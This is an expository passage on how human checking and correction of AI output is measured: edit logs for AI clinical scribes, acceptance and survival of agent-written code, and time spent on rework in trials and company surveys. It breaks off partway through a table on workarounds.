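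Edits made in another program can also be missing from the vendor's log. In Melbourne, the scribe software stored the transcripts and drafts, but the final notes were in the hospital's record system. The ethics committee required labels at the beginning and end of each AI-generated note, and a researcher used them to find the final text and extract it by hand. A vendor without access to those records would see only the changes doctors made in its own software. If a doctor pasted a draft into the hospital's system and corrected a dose there, the vendor's log would show an unedited draft.

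### Effort that leaves few edits

Translation researchers often divide effort into three kinds, following Hans Krings, who studied people correcting machine translations. *Technical effort* is the typing, deleting and moving of text. *Temporal effort* is the time the work takes, and *cognitive effort* is the thinking needed to find a fault and decide how to fix it. Edit distance is a rough measure of technical effort alone. It misses some of that too, because an editor who types three alternatives before settling on a fourth leaves only one substitution in the final text.

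The other two kinds of effort don't necessarily increase with the number of edits. Snover and colleagues' annotators had to think harder to make fewer changes, while copying an existing translation would have been easier but produced a higher score. The irregular editing times in the English-to-Czech experiment also suggest that more edits don't necessarily take more time.

The Melbourne study nevertheless estimated editing time from the number of words changed. Akhlaghi and colleagues divided the 20,414 added and deleted words by a typing speed of 52 words a minute, which gives about 6.5 hours. They allowed separately for reading the drafts at a normal adult speed. Under these assumptions, typing a corrected dose takes about a second, with no extra time for looking up the right one. This may be reasonable for a doctor adding details from memory, but is much less plausible for one who has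 to find an old prescription.

Dividing edit distance by something other than the length of the text can make the figures even harder to interpret. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* (Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI scribe in Catalan primary care. It calculated the character-level Levenshtein distance, converted it to words by assuming six characters per word, and divided the result by the length of the consultation.

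Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues classed fewer than 24 corrected words per minute of consultation as a low burden, and three-quarters of the samples fell into this category. A doctor could correct almost 240 words in a ten-minute consultation and still be in it, which is more than the 203 words in the median final note in Melbourne. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their categories for convenience and had not validated them. They interpret the results as a sign of good initial quality, but the categories alone can't establish that.

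### What zero edits can mean

In the Catalan study, 26 percent of drafts had no edits. Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues describe these drafts as directly usable, but warn that an unedited note is not necessarily correct and that the lack of edits may reflect automation bias.

| What the doctor did | Recorded edits | Error in the signed note? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every dose against the chart and found them all correct | 0 | No |
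| Read the draft but overlooked a wrong dose | 0 | Yes |
| Signed the draft without opening it | 0 | Possibly |
| Fixed a wrong dose in another program | 0 in the scribe's log | No |
| Ignored the draft and wrote a separate note | 0 in some logs | Depends on the doctor's note |

Edit distance, like an override log, provides little evidence of careful checking, and a hospital that judged diligence by the number of edits would give its doctors a reason to make pointless changes.

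At UC Davis, if serious errors were as common in unedited drafts as in the drafts physicians rated, roughly 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error uncorrected. The real number is probably lower, because a doctor who notices a serious error will usually fix it. This can't be confirmed from the published results, which don't include how many of the 143 untouched drafts contained errors.

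The Davis team recommends tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time, because a change may show that physicians are reviewing notes more or less carefully. These shares would reveal more than the median. If half the doctors stopped reading their drafts while the other half edited more heavily, both shares would rise, but the median might hardly move.

A rise in unedited notes could also mean that the scribe had improved. Data on how long each doctor had the draft open would help show whether the notes had been read. Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues excluded reviews shorter than ten seconds from their analysis of review times to avoid spurious values, but a hospital looking for unread notes would want to start with those short reviews.

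## Acceptance, retention and later changes in AI-written code

Software teams rarely have to extract final versions by hand, as the researcher in Melbourne did, because they use *version control*, a system that stores every saved change with its author, date and a short description. But people correct a lot of AI-written code before they save it to that system, so those corrections aren't recorded.

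### From suggestion to merge

A programmer can accept a coding assistant's suggestion with a keystroke and then edit it. A *commit* is a set of changes saved to the project's history. A *pull request* is a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared code. After colleagues or automated tools have reviewed the request, someone *merges* it, which adds the changes to the shared code.

| Stage | What the records usually contain | Human fixes that can vanish |
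|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Whether the programmer accepted it | Correct code typed in place of a rejected suggestion |
| Local editing | In some tools, how much accepted text remains after a set time | Every change made before the first commit |
| Commit | The changed lines and the committer's name | Edits to AI-written code that enters the history in the same commit |
| Review | Comments and any commits added to the request | Faults that someone raised in a chat or fixed before opening the request |
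| Merge | The final version | Separate fixes, if the team combines all commits into one |
| Later modification | Each changed line, and who committed the change | The reason, unless the description gives it |

The refund function mishandles the last day of the month because a comparison is wrong. If the programmer corrects the comparison before the first commit, the history contains only the correct version. If the programmer commits the function first and corrects it an hour later, the history shows a one-line change. That change can disappear if the team *squashes* the pull request, which means merging all its commits as one.

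### Accepted code that programmers rewrite

An *acceptance rate* is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Accepting and undoing a suggestion are both easy, so a programmer may accept code before deciding whether it is right. Some accept it to run tests or see the editor's error warnings. Others accept it for its structure, intending to replace the details. For example, a programmer might accept a ten-line function because the first line lists the right inputs, then rewrite the other nine.

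Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions and rewrite 12 of those 30 within ten minutes. The acceptance rate is 30 percent, but only 18 suggestions remain in recognizable form. If the assistant gets worse but its code looks just as plausible, programmers might still accept 30 and rewrite 20, and the recorded acceptance rate would not change.

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), GitHub's researchers checked whether accepted suggestions from its Copilot assistant were still unchanged, or mostly unchanged by edit distance, at intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes. The acceptance rate matched programmers' own sense of their productivity better than these retention figures did. But feeling productive is weak evidence that the code is correct, and a ten-minute check misses a fix made after a test fails an hour later.

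*Reading Between the Lines*, another early study, helps explain why acceptance is ambiguous. Mozannar and colleagues recorded 21 programmers using Copilot, then asked them to label what they had been doing throughout the session. The labels included editing the last suggestion and putting off thinking about a suggestion. When a programmer accepts code but puts off checking it, the log records the acceptance before the programmer has judged the code.

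Both studies were done when assistants mostly completed lines or functions. Coding agents can now do a whole task and open a pull request themselves, so the closest equivalent to accepting a suggestion is merging the pull request. Researchers have begun to study who adds commits to agents' pull requests, how often merged code needs a fix, and how long its lines last over several months. Many use AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

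### Human commits in agents' pull requests

A pull request opened by an agent may also contain a person's work. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) classified the commits in 3,940 merged pull requests from four of these agents. In 54.1 percent of the requests, every commit carried an agent's mark. The other 45.9 percent had at least one commit without a mark, which could have come from a person, an automated tool or an agent that left no mark. They could not do this for Codex, which accounted for another 2,834 merged requests, because its commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login.

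Inspecting requests by hand produces a much lower figure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 364 merged requests from agents and found that reviewers had applied commits in 28 of them (7.7 percent). Another 28 showed a loop of feedback and revision, 288 showed neither, and 20 were unclear. Codex produced 167 of the requests, and reviewers applied commits in only one of these. Excluding Codex, the share is about 14 percent. People who use Codex may ask for corrections before the request is open, and those corrections wouldn't be visible in the request.

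In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) audited 325 merged pull requests to see whether anyone, not only reviewers, had made substantive changes. They labeled 67.1 percent as the agent's work, 21.8 percent as mixed, 6.2 percent as human work and the rest as unclear. AIDev had credited all 325 to agents. The three studies' estimates differ partly because they count different things, and none identifies which human changes corrected an error.

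A reviewer can also correct an agent without writing any code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that about 26 percent of people's review comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests. If a human reviewer notices the month-end error and tells the agent to fix it, the agent makes the commit, so a count of human commits would miss the correction.

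In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 71 percent of the agents' requests had a recorded review, but software wrote all the comments in 58 percent of those reviewed requests. About 30 percent of the agents' requests therefore had a recorded human review. Duma and colleagues point out that maintainers may inspect code without commenting, so people may have checked some of the other 70 percent.

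The number of commits in a request may be a useful warning of later fixes, even when it is unclear who wrote the commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' merged requests within the same project, adjusting for the number of files. A request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days of the merge. This fits the earlier formula, since more errors will usually remain in drafts that started with more, even if people fix most of them. But difficult tasks could also produce both more commits and more errors.

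### How long merged code lasts

Code *survives* until someone modifies or deletes it. Many lines are still unmodified when a study ends, and researchers have watched some of them for longer than others. *Survival analysis*, which medicine uses to study how long patients live, can handle such incomplete histories. It estimates the share of lines still unmodified after time t as

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over each time up to t at which someone modified a line

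Here d is the number of lines modified at that time, and n is the number that were still unmodified and under observation just before it. Suppose a study follows 100 lines. Programmers modify 10 of them on day 10, observation ends for 30 others on day 20, and programmers modify 6 of the remaining 60 on day 30. Estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Subtracting the 16 modified lines from the original 100 would give 84 percent, because it assumes that the 30 lines that dropped out stayed unmodified through day 30.

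Researchers usually compare agent code with human code by reporting a *hazard ratio*. If programmers modify 8 of every 10,000 surviving agent lines on a given day and 10 of every 10,000 surviving human lines, the hazard ratio for agent code is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that agent code is changing more slowly than human code. The ratio doesn't show which code had more errors, because people also modify correct code.

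Rahman and Shihab used this method to test the claim that agent code is "disposable", or soon rewritten. The first version of their paper followed 210,184 lines in 201 projects and reported a hazard ratio of 0.84 for agent code. The revised version follows 648,959 lines in 215 projects and reports a ratio of 0.83 when each pull request counts equally. When each line counts equally, the ratio is 0.91 and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

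The headline ratios are similar in the two versions, but the underlying percentages are about half as large in the revised one. In the first version, people or agents had modified 53.9 percent of agent lines and 69.3 percent of human lines by the end of 2025. In the revised version, which weights each request equally, the figures are 28.0 and 34.5 percent. Different methods for following a line through later commits may explain much of the difference.

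### The same lines, different verdicts

The follow-up paper *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tests how much such choices matter, starting with the 2,802 merged pull requests from the revised study. The two papers therefore share most of their data, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Rahman and colleagues were left with 644,177 lines after removing generated files and *vendored* code (other people's code copied into a project). The pull requests were all merged before August 2025 and the observation ran until the end of December, so every line had at least five months to be modified. The researchers compared human code with code from two groups of agents. The first group was Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers direct to varying degrees. The second was Devin alone, which developers give whole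 tasks.

Their preferred tracker follows the identity of each line, so it can recognize a line that has moved or whose file has been renamed. An alternative, the line-number tracker, checks the text now at the line's original number. If a programmer inserts a new line at the top of a file, the lines below move down and can look modified although nobody changed them. In a manual check, 98.7 percent of the modifications reported by the identity tracker were real, compared with 35.9 percent for the line-number tracker. On the same sample of human code, the identity tracker recorded modifications to 29.0 percent of lines and the line-number tracker to 64.5 percent. The first version of *Will It Survive?* also used line numbers, which may be why its modification rates were so high.

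The identity tracker makes mistakes too, missing about 7 percent of modified lines, often because the file contained an identical line elsewhere. Even with this tracker, the hazard ratio depends heavily on other choices.

| Measurement | Four supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request counts once | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 0.83 | 1.56 |
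| Each line counts once, with vendored and generated files included | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Each line counts once, using only requests followed for at least eight months | too few requests | 1.70 |
| Each line counts once, compared only within the same project | 0.81 | 1.06 |

One pull request explains most of the effect of weighting on Devin's result. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7 percent of all Devin's lines in the study, and programmers had modified only 4.8 percent of the lines it added. This request makes Devin's code look durable when every line counts equally, but it has no more influence than any other when every pull request counts equally.

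Vendored and generated files affect the results mainly through human pull requests, which contained 96 percent of the vendored lines, most of them in a single bundled file. Projects regenerate such files as a whole, so including them makes human code look short-lived. A company that included them could easily conclude that its agents write much more durable code than its programmers do.

The length of the observation period affects how agent and human code compare. A month after merging, 88.8 percent of lines from the supervised agents, 88.2 percent of Devin's and 90.4 percent of people's were still unmodified, so agent code seemed to change slightly sooner. By the end of the study, though, programmers and agents had modified a larger share of human lines than of agent lines. Setting a minimum period can also remove important cases. Requiring eight months of follow-up excludes Devin's largest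 request and 141 others, and raises Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.70. When Rahman and colleagues excluded the same requests but followed the rest for only five months, the ratio was almost the same (1.72), so the exclusions caused the increase.

The choice of comparison group affects both the estimate and its certainty. Some projects rewrite their code often, and an agent used mainly in those projects will seem to produce short-lived code. Comparing lines only within a project avoids this problem, but only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code. The 95 percent confidence interval for that comparison ran from 0.41 to 2.08, so Devin's code could have been changing at anywhere from less than half to about twice the rate of human code.

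Results can also look much more certain than they are. If one commit reformats 500 lines, a statistical model that treats every line as independent counts one decision as 500 pieces of evidence. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses of Devin that compared code across projects. When they treated lines as independent, 15 analyses showed Devin's code changing significantly sooner than human code, but only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, about the number expected by chance.

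The evidence that AI-written code lasts longer than human code is stronger for the supervised agents. Their code lasted significantly longer in 24 of 44 combinations of measurement choices, showed no significant difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. The longer survival came mainly from Copilot's code. Within the same projects, Copilot's hazard ratio was 0.65, while the results for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. Devin's code lasted longer in one of the 44 combinations, showed no significant difference in 40, and changed sooner in three.

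Even a well-measured average can be a poor guide to a single project. In one project, programmers or agents had modified 17.2 percent of the lines written by supervised agents and 93.2 percent of the lines written by humans. In another, the figures were 73.3 and 1.3 percent, although the 73.3 percent figure covers only 30 lines.

### Who changes agent code later

Rahman and colleagues found that people authored 87.7 percent of the commits that later modified agent code. The share fell to 83.7 percent when the researchers also attributed to agents any commit whose description named a coding agent as co-author. When agents modified agent code, they almost always changed their own work. Devin typically made its changes 2.8 days after the merge, and Copilot made its changes after 42 days.

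Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent opened 69.6 percent of the pull requests that fixed agents' merged work, while people opened 27.4 percent. The apparent conflict with Rahman and colleagues' finding may come from what each study counted. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only confirmed fixes within 30 days, while Rahman and colleagues counted any commit that changed a line, including new features and style changes. Agents could make most of the early fixes while people make most of the changes overall.

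An agent that opens a fix may also not have found the fault. If a user reports that a refund failed and a programmer asks the agent to repair it, the agent opens the pull request. The record would then show the agent fixing its own error, even though a person noticed it and another requested the repair.

Within 30 days, 22.9 percent of agents' merged requests had a later fix that touched one of the same files, but only 4.5 percent had one that corrected the original change. Counting every later fix to the same file as a correction of the agent's work would therefore have given a figure about five times too high. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used an AI model to judge most of these cases, and a person who checked a sample of the fixes it had identified agreed with 90 percent of them.

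In projects with both agent and human code, the odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is consistent with the longer survival of Copilot's code, because a one-line repair in a thousand-line pull request barely affects how many lines survive, but the whole request counts as having needed a fix.

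### What survival cannot reveal

Both survival papers track code only after a team merges it, so they miss any earlier corrections in the editor or during review. An agent could make twice as many errors without changing the survival figures if people rewrote all the extra faulty lines before the merge.

AIDev attributes a whole pull request to the agent, so any lines that people rewrote before merging would count as agent code. If those lines last for years, the human corrections would improve the agent's survival record.

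Pull requests labeled as human can also be mislabeled. In a sample of 200, Rahman and colleagues estimated that 5.5 percent showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or its description. They estimated that this level of mislabeling would not reverse the direction of their results, but they could not detect AI help that left no trace. GitHub's separate record of who committed each change did not help them tell people from agents, because most of the later commits had gone through GitHub's own web account.

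A serious error can remain for years in a function that no customer uses, while programmers may rewrite correct code every month. Lines in test files also tend to last longer, and Rahman and Shihab found that these files held 35.6 percent of the lines written by supervised agents and 24.1 percent of those written by people. The groups still differed in how long their lines lasted after adjustment for this and for each file's history. Rahman and Shihab suggest that clear responsibility for the code might help explain the difference, but they did not measure responsibility.

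Programmers also change correct code when requirements change. If a company extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, someone has to modify the refund function. To separate such changes from repairs, Rahman and colleagues had three AI models classify 5,303 later commits by purpose and checked the results against 618 that a person labeled. After correcting for the models' errors, they estimated that about a quarter of the commits fixed defects, and they found no clear difference in this share between agent and human code.

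Commit descriptions can also be misleading. In one project, a commit labeled "fix" changed 128 lines that Devin had written, and simple keyword rules classified it as a bug repair. The commit updated the code's style to pass an automated check, and in 111 of the lines it changed only names, values or formatting.

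## Time spent checking and fixing

Rework time includes the time a programmer spends reading AI-written code as well as changing it. A project's history shows which lines the programmer changed, but not how long they spent reading first. They may study 300 lines for half an hour and then rewrite a single comparison, or change nothing.

Timing this work can also reveal a decline that a quality report conceals. A manager who timed the team that handles 1,000 drafts a month would have seen its work grow by 1,000 minutes in April. Such timing is rare, though. O'Kane and colleagues found in their review of AI scribes that studies seldom measured how much work it takes to edit the drafts.

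### The parts of rework time

Correcting an AI draft can involve *reading* it, *verifying* it against something else, such as a prescription, a source document or a test result, and *fixing* it by editing the text. A doctor can type "500 mg" over "one pump" in seconds, but first has to read the draft and may have to look up the dose.

If a draft is too poor to edit, the doctor can ask the system for another one. This is *re-prompting*, and it includes writing the new instruction, waiting, and reading the new draft. The doctor can also discard the draft and write the note by hand, which is *redoing*. Other people do some of the work, as when a pharmacist phones about a dose the doctor overlooked.

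A timer that runs from the first keystroke to the last would measure little besides the fix itself. It would also miss the time people need to regain their train of thought after each correction, which could add up for doctors interrupted as often as those Vase observed.

### Net saving

An AI tool saves time only if the whole job takes less time with it:

net saving = time without AI − (prompting and waiting + reading + verifying + fixing + re-prompting + redoing + time passed to others)

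The comparison is fair only if the finished work is equally good in both cases. Otherwise people could "save" time by checking less.

In this invented example, a newsroom uses an AI tool to draft stories about company earnings. The figures are average minutes per story.

| Work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first draft, or prompting and waiting for it | 40 | 3 |
| Reading it through | 3 | 6 |
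| Verifying figures and quotations | 7 | 15 |
| Fixing | 3 | 8 |
| Re-prompting | 0 | 5 |
| Redoing abandoned drafts | 0 | 6 |
| Editor's time | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 58 |

With AI, the first draft takes 3 minutes instead of 40, but the newsroom saves only 2 minutes per story. Verifying an AI draft takes longer because reporters who write a story themselves already know where each number came from. Redoing drafts adds an average of 6 minutes per story, because in three stories out of 20 the reporter gives up on the draft and spends the usual 40 minutes writing.

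The reporter's time per story falls from 53 minutes to 43, while the editor's rises from 7 to 15. A reporter who claims to save 10 minutes per story is therefore right, but the editor spends 8 minutes more, so together they save only 2 minutes.

In real work, the first term of the formula is the hardest to measure, because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used a language model to estimate, from records of work with coding agents, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without the agents. METR (2026) cautions that engineers usually do tasks they specialize in, so they would have been faster than the model assumes. It also cautions that the analysis covered only seven METR staff, and that the researchers had only 34 known task times to check the model's estimates against.

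People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher spends 20 minutes building a data dashboard with an AI tool, and it would have taken a day by hand, the formula gives a saving of most of a day. But if the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI, building it added 20 minutes to that day's work.

### Why checking has no clear end

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote about the *verification burden* of AI in The Conversation in November 2026. Wilkins (2026) summarizes her argument in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*. People usually know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough. Someone checking a draft has to decide what to check and how, without knowing whether there is an error, where it might be or what it might look like. They also remain responsible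 for work they have partly delegated.

Suppose a clinic note contains 20 facts, each of which takes 30 seconds to verify, and one draft in ten has exactly one wrong fact. If a doctor spends 5 minutes verifying ten facts and finds them all correct, the chance that the note contains a wrong fact falls from 10 percent to about 5. Checking the other ten would show whether it does, but would take another 5 minutes and probably find nothing wrong. If the doctor verifies every fact in every note, finding each wrong fact takes an average of 100 minutes. Even then, the doctor has checked only what the note contains, and a search for omissions could continue indefinitely.

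Wilkins concludes that AI is more trouble than it is worth. Feigh explains why checking can expand to fill the available time, but doesn't establish how long people spend on it or whether they still benefit from AI overall.

### Four ways to time the work

| Method | What it counts as work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Health-record audit log | Activity in the record, such as time in notes or use after hours | Edits in the scribe's own program, phone calls and thinking away from the screen |
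| Screen or keystroke recording | Visible activity, sorted into categories | Whether a still screen means thought or a coffee break |
| Randomized trial | Time on tasks with and without AI | Colleagues' time, unless someone records it, and people or tasks that stay out of the trial |
| Self-report | Whatever people remember as checking or fixing | Forgotten work and mistaken beliefs about how long the job would have taken without AI |

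Researchers can combine these methods. A randomized trial, for instance, still needs some way to time each task.

Hospital studies usually measure time with audit logs because the record system already collects them. O'Kane and colleagues report that before-and-after studies generally found that doctors spent less time writing each note once they had an AI scribe, but most of these studies had no control group. One trial compared two commercial scribes with usual care and found modest changes in time spent on notes. Only one of the scribes did better than usual care.

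Several studies that found doctors spent less time in notes also found that the notes had become longer. A colleague may later need more time to find a fact in a longer note. The log would count the time saved by the doctor who signed the note, but it would record the extra time under the colleague's name, if at all.

O'Kane and colleagues reviewed simulation studies that timed editing directly and found that clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. The earlier Melbourne estimate, which converted changed words into typing time, was only about 1.6 minutes per visit, excluding reading time. The products and notes differed, but the gap is consistent with people spending much of their editing time on things other than typing.

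Whether the 4.5 minutes are a net loss or a net saving depends on how long the same clinicians would have taken to write the notes themselves. Simulation may also change how people edit. A doctor with no patient waiting has time to check more carefully, and one who never met the patient may need longer to decide whether a detail is right.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known evidence on AI and working time comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial of AI tools that programmers used between February and June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

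The developers listed real tasks they wanted to complete, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Whether they could use AI for a task was then decided by a simulated coin flip. When AI was allowed, they could still choose not to use it. The tools they used were mostly Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and two of Anthropic's Claude models. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and logged their own time before and after a colleague reviewed the code.

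The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time on tasks by 24 percent, and afterward they believed the reduction had been 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI.

The participants predicted task times reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both conditions. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is what people have to estimate in a survey about saved time.

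Most developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labeled their activity at intervals of about ten seconds. In 44 tasks with AI and usable recordings, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4 percent waiting for it. For the 119-minute task, those shares would be about 11 and 5 minutes. AI lengthened the task by 19 minutes, so on these figures the developers would still have been slightly slower even if checking and waiting had taken no time.

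The 9 percent probably understates rework. Testing and debugging had their own category, so time spent checking whether AI-written code worked could have been counted there. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's proposals, and some spent a long time on proposals they later rejected. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted everything and did the work by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56 percent often had to make major changes to it.

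The trial counted the developers' own time, including time spent on changes their reviewers asked for, but not the reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, because these developers knew their code unusually well and AI seemed to help more with unfamiliar tasks.

### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

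These results are easy to misread because METR describes the first one as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. The estimate for the original developers went from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, says it stayed essentially the same.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR calls the data an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) and says it will redesign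 the experiment.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports part of this explanation. It estimates a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back mostly such tasks, the experiment would underestimate the average saving.

Coding agents also made the timing less reliable, because developers often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks. Logging an hour for each task gives a total of three hours. Dividing the hour equally gives 20 minutes per task, which is closer to the truth, but few people could say afterward how they had divided their attention.

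METR's newest experiment, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants in this pilot had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used AI, the result can't be used to calculate the net time saved by either model.

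Self-reports have meanwhile become much more optimistic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

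In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had spent about 11 weeks reviewing the company's data, considered these answers very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The polls concern individual employees' speed and METR's estimate concerns the whole company's pace, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat the polls as a measurement.

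Programmers are therefore probably faster with current tools than the 2025 result suggests. How much faster is uncertain, and none of the later results gives a new figure for the share of time people spend checking and fixing.

### Company surveys

Several software companies have asked workers how much time they spend on AI's mistakes. The results are self-reported, and the companies sell products related to the problem.

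In a survey by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, most people said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of the saved time went into rework such as rewriting and fact-checking. IT Brew's *AI rework is a nagging problem, even as technology booms* (2026) puts the share at about 37 percent and the sample at 3,200 leaders and employees.

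Zapier, which sells automation tools, surveyed more than 1,100 people who use AI at American companies. According to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, respondents spent an average of four and a half hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, yet 92 percent said AI made them more productive. Both could be true if AI saves them more time than they spend fixing its output.

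*Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026), a headline about a survey by Use.AI, treats correction as separate from work, though an editor or a doctor would count it as part of the job.

Zapier's figure of four and a half hours of cleanup a week can't reliably be combined with Workday's figure of 37 percent of the time AI saves, because the surveys reached different people and asked about different things. Fact-checking a correct draft, for example, may count as rework in one survey and not in another. Together, the two figures would imply that AI saves about 12 hours a week, but most people in the Workday survey reported saving seven hours at most.

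A survey by Foxit, which sells PDF software, shows how a small error in estimated time savings can turn a net gain into a loss, even when checking time is counted. In TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity*, a Foxit marketing executive reports that business executives saved 4 hours and 36 minutes a week with AI and spent 4 hours and 20 minutes validating its output, for a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users saved 3 hours and 36 minutes and spent 3 hours and 50 minutes, for a net loss of 14 minutes. If the executives' true saving was 10 percent smaller than they thought, their gain would become a loss of about 12 minutes. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI by far more than that.

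### Hours that nobody counts

Checking drafts without changing them can take most of a team's time. In March, the team with 1,000 drafts edited 90 and left 910 unchanged. Checking those 910 took 1,820 of its 2,450 minutes. A company that timed only the work on edited drafts would miss nearly three-quarters of the total.

Work outside normal hours is also easy to overlook. If a clinic measures only scheduled sessions, a doctor who moves the editing to nine in the evening will seem to have saved time. Audit logs can capture after-hours work. O'Kane and colleagues describe one study in which after-hours documentation rose when doctors started using a scribe and fell by the end, so measuring only the first weeks or only the last would have given opposite results. Human scribes also reviewed the notes in that study, so some of the checking had moved to them.

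Work often moves to colleagues with less planning. *Workslop* is AI-generated material that looks finished but isn't good enough to use. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis* cites research by Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp in which each instance took a colleague about two hours to rework. The sender might honestly report having saved an hour. The article *AI Debt* compares this to borrowing that someone else has to repay, and argues that organizations should measure the whole workflow instead of each user's savings.

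Software teams show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* describes data from Faros AI, an engineering analytics company, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output. The data can't establish that AI caused all of this. A survey of only the people writing the code would have missed the reviewers' extra work. Totals of time spent also leave out code still waiting for review.

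Rework time can fall because people have become less careful. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. In Zapier's survey, workers without AI training spent less time on cleanup than trained workers, but fewer of them said AI made them more productive (69 percent compared with 94 percent). *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) warns that when expert reviewers resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust AI content more and sign it off quickly.

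If the team in March had checked only every second draft, its rework time would have halved to 1,225 minutes, but many more errors would have got through. Better drafts alone could not have saved that much time, because checking all 1,000 drafts at 2 minutes each would take 2,000 minutes even if there were no errors to fix. Recording checking and fixing time separately would therefore help a manager interpret a fall in rework time. If fixing time falls while people check as many drafts as before and spend as long on each, the drafts may have improved. If checking time falls, someone needs to find out whether the drafts have become easier to check or people have stopped reading them.

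## Workarounds and whether they get reported

A doctor can work around an AI scribe's dosing errors by no longer letting it write doses, instead of retyping each wrong one. The doctor then has no wrong doses to fix, so the scribe's edit log shows fewer corrections, although the scribe is as unreliable with numbers as before.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), a departure from what a system's designers intended counts as a workaround even if no written rule forbids it. This definition suits AI tools because few workplaces have rules about how to speak to an AI scribe.

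### Four ways around an unreliable tool

These invented examples show how a workaround can keep a fault out of the usual records.

| Workaround | Example | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Using only the reliable parts | A doctor inserts the drafted history but writes the treatment plan by hand | Nobody edits the drafted plan, because nobody used it |
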